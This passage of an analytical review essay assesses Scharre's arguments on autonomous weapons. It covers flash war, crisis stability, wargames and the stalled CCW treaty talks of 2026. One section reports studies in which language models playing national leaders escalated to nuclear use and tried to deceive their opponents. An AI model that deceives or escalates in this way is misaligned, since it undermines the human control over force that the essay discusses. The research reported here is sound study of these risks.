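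Still, one side can sometimes stop a runaway loop without an outside authority. Either bookseller could have ended the price war by capping its own price. A state could likewise limit how far its weapons may respond without approval, though it would risk losing the exchange if its rival had no such limit. On collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought Washington should take the lead on safety rules even without Beijing's agreement (Breaking Defense, 2024).

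Deaths in a flash war can't be undone the way stock exchanges canceled tens of thousands of trades after the flash crash, but leaders can decline to retaliate. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis, recalled that the president's advisers had agreed beforehand to attack if the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When it happened, they wondered whether it was an accident and held back, which they could do only because they had not programmed the decision into a machine.

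### Haste in a crisis

In chapter 18, Scharre connects flash war to the older theory of crisis stability, the degree to which a tense standoff can pass without accident, haste or fear turning it into war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking on deterrence, thought the greatest source of danger that armed forces could create was the advantage of shooting first or retaliating quickly. Scharre argues that autonomous weapons raise this danger by shortening the time for decisions. Leaders could then lose control of escalation even if every weapon worked as designed.

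But he also thinks autonomy could make a crisis more stable in some ways. If one side's weapons need a link to their operators, its opponent has a reason to begin a war by attacking satellites and radio networks. Weapons that can fight without those links make such a surprise attack less useful, but commanders can't recall them if leaders agree to stop fighting. Semiautonomous weapons that find targets and wait for approval might also help by giving people more time to decide.

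Scharre takes much of this from Michael Horowitz, who asked which dangers autonomy creates and which it only makes worse. Horowitz imagined autonomous American ships enforcing the blockade of Cuba in 1962, programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. If Moscow had believed this, it alone would have had to choose between war and retreat. But Washington could not have proved what the software would do without revealing the software itself. Later survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government might therefore want the loss of control that Scharre fears.

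Speed may not be decisive for nuclear powers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists faster warfare among several risks, but concludes that AI's effect will depend fundamentally on whether each side could still retaliate after a first strike. A government that is confident it could retaliate has less reason to hurry.

### Drone losses and wargames

The book describes several drone incidents that did not lead to a larger conflict, which is evidence against the idea that such incidents easily lead to war. Syria shot down an American drone in 2015, and Turkey shot down a presumed Russian one a few months later. Pakistan said it had shot down an Indian drone over Kashmir. In 2016 China seized a small American underwater drone and soon returned it. Scharre suggests that one reason these incidents didn't escalate is that most of the drones were clearly in another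 country's airspace. He is more worried about disputed places such as the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. In 2013 Japan announced it would shoot down drones that entered its territory there, and China said it would treat an attack on one of its drones as an act of war.

Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes an experiment by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg on reactions to drone losses. In 2017 he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Every team heard that a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Three teams learned that four crew members had died, and all three approved strikes on the attacker's forces. The other four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and they were much more restrained.

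There were only seven teams, but the result fits the real shootdowns. It suggests that uncrewed weapons could leave more room to avoid escalation in a crisis, at least until somebody dies. It doesn't test the flash-war argument directly, because people decided how to respond in every case. Weapons that returned fire automatically would do so without the kind of discussion in which the teams chose restraint.

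RAND, an American research organization, ran a game closer to Scharre's scenario. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), RAND's interview with the project's leader, Yuna Wong, describes a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have autonomous systems. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and she said it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage.

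RAND's report on the game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), attributes inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. Players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which means they might remove human control at the most dangerous moment. This is the best support for Scharre among the wargames, but it comes from one exploratory game that used no real autonomous weapons. The result shows that experienced people found the scenario believable and hard to manage, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the scenario is.

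CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test from 2023. Researchers varied how advanced a rival's AI was in a simulated crisis and observed no change in the players' strategies. This is evidence against the idea that merely facing a rival with better AI makes leaders reckless, although the machines in the game did not fight each other.

### Language models in command

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the role of national leaders. These experiments test machines as advisers or decision-makers, not as weapons that detect and fire on one another.

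In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This happened even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

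Those models are now old, and simple changes to a model's settings or instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its output to almost nothing lowered its average escalation score by 48 percent. Instructing it to consider de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 percent and stopped nuclear strikes entirely. But no setting eliminated escalation, and a rival might choose different instructions.

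Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, first announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

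The results bear on Scharre's claims about haste and accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all those with one. Since the deadlines came with different scenarios, Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. The simulation also sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war twice, and both times it had chosen a lesser step that an accident escalated. This is close to what Scharre fears, but the game's design partly explains it, because accidents could only make things worse.

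Payne's games also weaken one of Scharre's explanations. Scharre writes in chapter 18 that machines could not imagine an opponent's intentions, which was a fair description in 2018. Payne's models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them, but they still escalated, so a better understanding of the enemy evidently does not guarantee restraint.

In other games, reported in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), two AI players who could set their own goals and describe their moves freely avoided war. They still avoided it after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each of the three setups just a few times, so they could not tell whether the models, the goals or the format caused the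 difference from Payne's results.

Caution is not always stabilizing, either. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which the American team that used AI was more cautious than the human team. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team, but backed down against the human team, which had sent warships through the Chinese blockade. A rule that keeps machines from escalating could therefore fail to prevent war if an opponent reads it as weakness.

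### No flash war since 2018

No flash war is publicly known to have happened since 2018. The evidence is least complete for cyberspace, where Scharre thought a flash war most plausible. When he wrote the book, he knew of no public example of automated counterattack, but he warned that secrecy makes it hard to be sure what hasn't happened in cyberspace.

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza are a weak test of Scharre's flash war argument, which is mainly about crises in which governments have not yet decided to fight. A mistaken attack can turn such a crisis into a war, but it may change little once governments have decided to fight, as they had in Ukraine and Gaza. Escalation within a war would also count as a flash war if opposing machines caused it, but the conditions for that hardly existed in either place. Human pilots still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, and Israel's targeting software in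 Gaza was not reacting to an enemy's machines.

In December 2025 Scharre repeated the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, still as a hypothetical. He again compared war with automated trading and said there was no good way to call a timeout in a war. But he now put more weight on large swarms fighting along a whole front, with commanders acting like coaches on the sidelines, and asked how anyone would end such a war. He thought war at a pace beyond human control might be several decades away. On that timescale, eight years without a flash war are only slight evidence against his argument.

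## Whether states would agree to limits: the forecast and the Geneva talks

Scharre's firmest prediction in the book, made in chapter 21, is that a ban on fully autonomous weapons is "almost certain not to pass in the CCW". The CCW, or Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is the UN treaty body in Geneva where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Any one of its members can block a decision. Even if a ban did pass, Scharre doubts that it would survive a war, because a software patch would be enough to let an armed robot that requires human approval fire without it.

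The CCW part of the forecast has held. On November 21, 2026, the CCW's 128 parties ended a week of talks without agreeing even to negotiate a treaty. Nobody can test the wartime part until a ban exists, but the recent history of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty supports it. Scharre listed that treaty as generally successful. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared Russia, although none of them was at war.

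### What restraint requires

Scharre draws three conditions for a limit to succeed from some forty past attempts to limit weapons. The line must be clear, the weapon's horror must outweigh its military usefulness, and states must be able to see that others are complying.

Scharre shows why a clear line matters by contrasting poison gas with the bombing of cities in the Second World War. "No gas" was an unambiguous rule, and the European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Britain and Germany also tried to spare cities, but their bombers were already attacking ships and military targets, and they could escalate from there to cities gradually. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, the British bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned their restraint.

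Gas is also an example of how states weigh a weapon's horror against its military usefulness. Nuclear weapons do far more harm, but they are too decisive for the states that have them to give up.

Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons is hard to verify because autonomy depends on software. Scharre concedes that some successful bans, including the 1925 protocol against gas, had no inspections. But soldiers know when they have been gassed, whereas a drone that needs a person's approval to attack can look identical to one that doesn't. Even after an attack, the victim may not know whether a person authorized it. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could not determine how much the Molniya's operators had specified, even though they could read its unencrypted computer. Scharre thinks fear of retaliation restrains states more than law does, but this fear is weak if nobody can detect the violation.

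States have made some progress on a clear line. On September 4, 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that this leaves key questions open. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon. The adopted text covers components "operating together", which could include a distant sensor that has only the potential to supply data. The description also fits Scharre's categories poorly. Aegis seems to qualify even when a crew is watching, because it can fire without an operator acting. A Harpy that destroys an unoccupied radar may not qualify, because nobody dies.

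### Four possible limits

Scharre sets out four options for states. The most ambitious is a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, was demanding. He thought the most sensible version would cover robotic vehicles that return to base. It would exempt fixed defenses, which people can supervise and switch off, and munitions such as the Harpy, which armed forces can't send on open-ended patrols. This distinction has held up poorly, because the Russian drones with the best claim to full autonomy, the V2U and the Molniya, destroy themselves when they attack, so his version would permit both.

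By 2026 the Geneva draft was only a partial ban. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would prohibit attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and acquiring any that cannot be used lawfully. It would permit the rest, subject to the existing laws of war. A state could apparently accept all of this and keep its Harpys. The CCW failed to open negotiations even on these limits, which are much weaker than the ban Scharre expected it to reject.

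Scharre was more hopeful about a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. Armed forces had no such weapons in service, so negotiators would not need to make exceptions. He argued that a crew can escape an attack on their tank by climbing out, but "a person can't stop being human", and he thought public revulsion might be decisive. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It presented this as an addition to the expert group's draft, so the idea has serious backing but is not yet in an agreed text. The war in Ukraine has also weakened Scharre's argument that such weapons would have little military use.

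A ban of this kind would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia deaths, since the Molniya was apparently looking for a propane tank. The second proposal in the ICRC's paper would cover them, because it would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. A gas station is not a military objective by nature, even if an army uses it.

Scharre's third option is a set of non-binding "rules of the road" for encounters between armed robots, such as "robotic vehicles should not fire unless fired upon". He expected these rules to collapse in a full-scale war, but their purpose is to prevent one. This is the option that addresses flash war, and states have done least about it. The US-led political declaration on military AI, launched in February 2023, is a call for governments to test their systems, train their operators and be able to shut down a system that misbehaves.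 More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration has no rules for encounters between armed robots.

In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is as clear as "no gas", and they reached it without a treaty. But it required little of them, since neither government had announced a plan to let a machine make that decision, and neither can check the other's software. The agreement also does not cover the drones and ships that Scharre expected to collide.

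The remaining option is a general principle about human judgment. Scharre suggests that a person should judge whether each attack is lawful, using specific information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and that the weapon should have limits on where, when and what it can attack. Unlike the other options, a rule like this would cover targeting software of the kind Israel used in Gaza, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has little of the information Scharre describes.

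This option has come furthest in Geneva. States can agree on a principle like this because each can interpret it differently. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the term the United States prefers, "judgment", with the one campaigners prefer, "control". 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean magazine, reports that the group later dropped phrases on human control and protection from its final text. Some references remained, but in a United Nations transcript Turkey's delegate denies that they create any standard beyond existing law or require constant human control.

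### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A majority of states wanted a treaty going into the November conference, though counts vary. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed over 70 states ready to negotiate on the draft, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half. By the end of the conference, around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the negotiations.

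Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, takes these details from NPR and Politico and cites two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

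Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Pro-treaty delegates made the concessions because they feared leaving with nothing.

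The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) describes the result as a softened agreement to extend discussions for two more years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The new mandate does go a little further than the one from 2023, quoted by the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The new one is to produce the instrument. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's urging, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention and did not depend on consensus, whereas the CCW's leaves the instrument's legal status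 open and gives every party a veto over the outcome.

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, and its votes show how much difference the veto makes. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. A year later, in resolution 80/57, it called on CCW parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States and Russia voted against this one, though the United States had supported the 2024 resolution.

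### Humanity or stability

The states that oppose a treaty mostly argue that the law already covers these weapons. The US government largely favors letting each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. The opposing states also have a strategic reason, which is that a ban might disarm only the states that obey it. Scharre states this more openly than their diplomats do. In 2018, the ban's supporters had no answer to how states that obeyed it would defend themselves against states that didn't.

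Supporters of limits reply that existing law was not written for the problems these weapons raise, and that the weapons will become too common to regulate if states delay. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The argument about delay is hard to dismiss after Zaporizhzhia, although opponents are right that deliberately attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon.

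Scharre criticized the campaigners for arguing almost entirely from harm to civilians, which he thought armed forces consider secondary to winning. Great powers have more often given up weapons that made war between them more likely. He thought autonomous weapons posed that danger, but he found "virtually no discussion" of it in Geneva. He also wrote that concern about civilians had never produced a successful preemptive ban. His own table includes at least a partial exception, the 1976 treaty against using the environment as a weapon. The table lists that treaty as a success, with civilian casualties as one of two motives, and he treats it as preemptive in the text.

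Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch gives the campaigners' side in the book. He does not expect every country to sign a ban, but he argues that a comprehensive one would create a stigma that affects even states that stay outside it. He also defends the campaign's refusal to define early on which weapons it wants banned, because an early definition would lead governments to start bargaining over exceptions. Scharre answers that putting off the definition worked for land mines because everyone already knew what a land mine was.

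In 2018, Scharre listed 22 supporters of a ban, none of them a major military power, and suspected that most simply wanted to constrain stronger states. By October 2026, Ireland had brought together 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, in support of a negotiating mandate. The humanitarian case had evidently persuaded democracies with advanced arms industries, which Scharre had not foreseen, but it did not persuade Russia or the United States. Even France and Germany settled in November for less than a fully binding treaty.

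Nobody made stability the central argument of the talks, so it is unknown whether that argument would have moved states. The Biden–Xi statement suggests that great powers will listen to such arguments when agreeing requires them to give up little. The choice of forum also limited the campaigners, because the CCW deals with weapons that are "excessively injurious" or indiscriminate, not with those that make crises more dangerous.

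Some supporters now want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for land mines and cluster munitions. No single country could block such a treaty. It would rely on the stigma Goose described to influence states already using or developing the weapons, including Russia.

### Limits without a treaty

The main American limit is still the Pentagon directive that Scharre helped write in 2012. It requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept that phrase and, like the original, banned no weapons. It also let supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles skip the special senior review, provided they attack objects and not people. The directive therefore treats antipersonnel autonomous weapons more strictly, as Scharre's second option would, but it requires a review instead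 of banning them.

In the 2026 dispute over the directive's definitions, Just Security's article defended them, while Horowitz and Kahn would replace them with a spectrum. The dispute matters in practice because a drone like the Molniya could escape the review if the propane tanks at one gas station count as a "discrete group" that a semiautonomous weapon may attack. Meanwhile, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

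One supplier, Anthropic, tried to set a limit by seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. According to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the designation, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.
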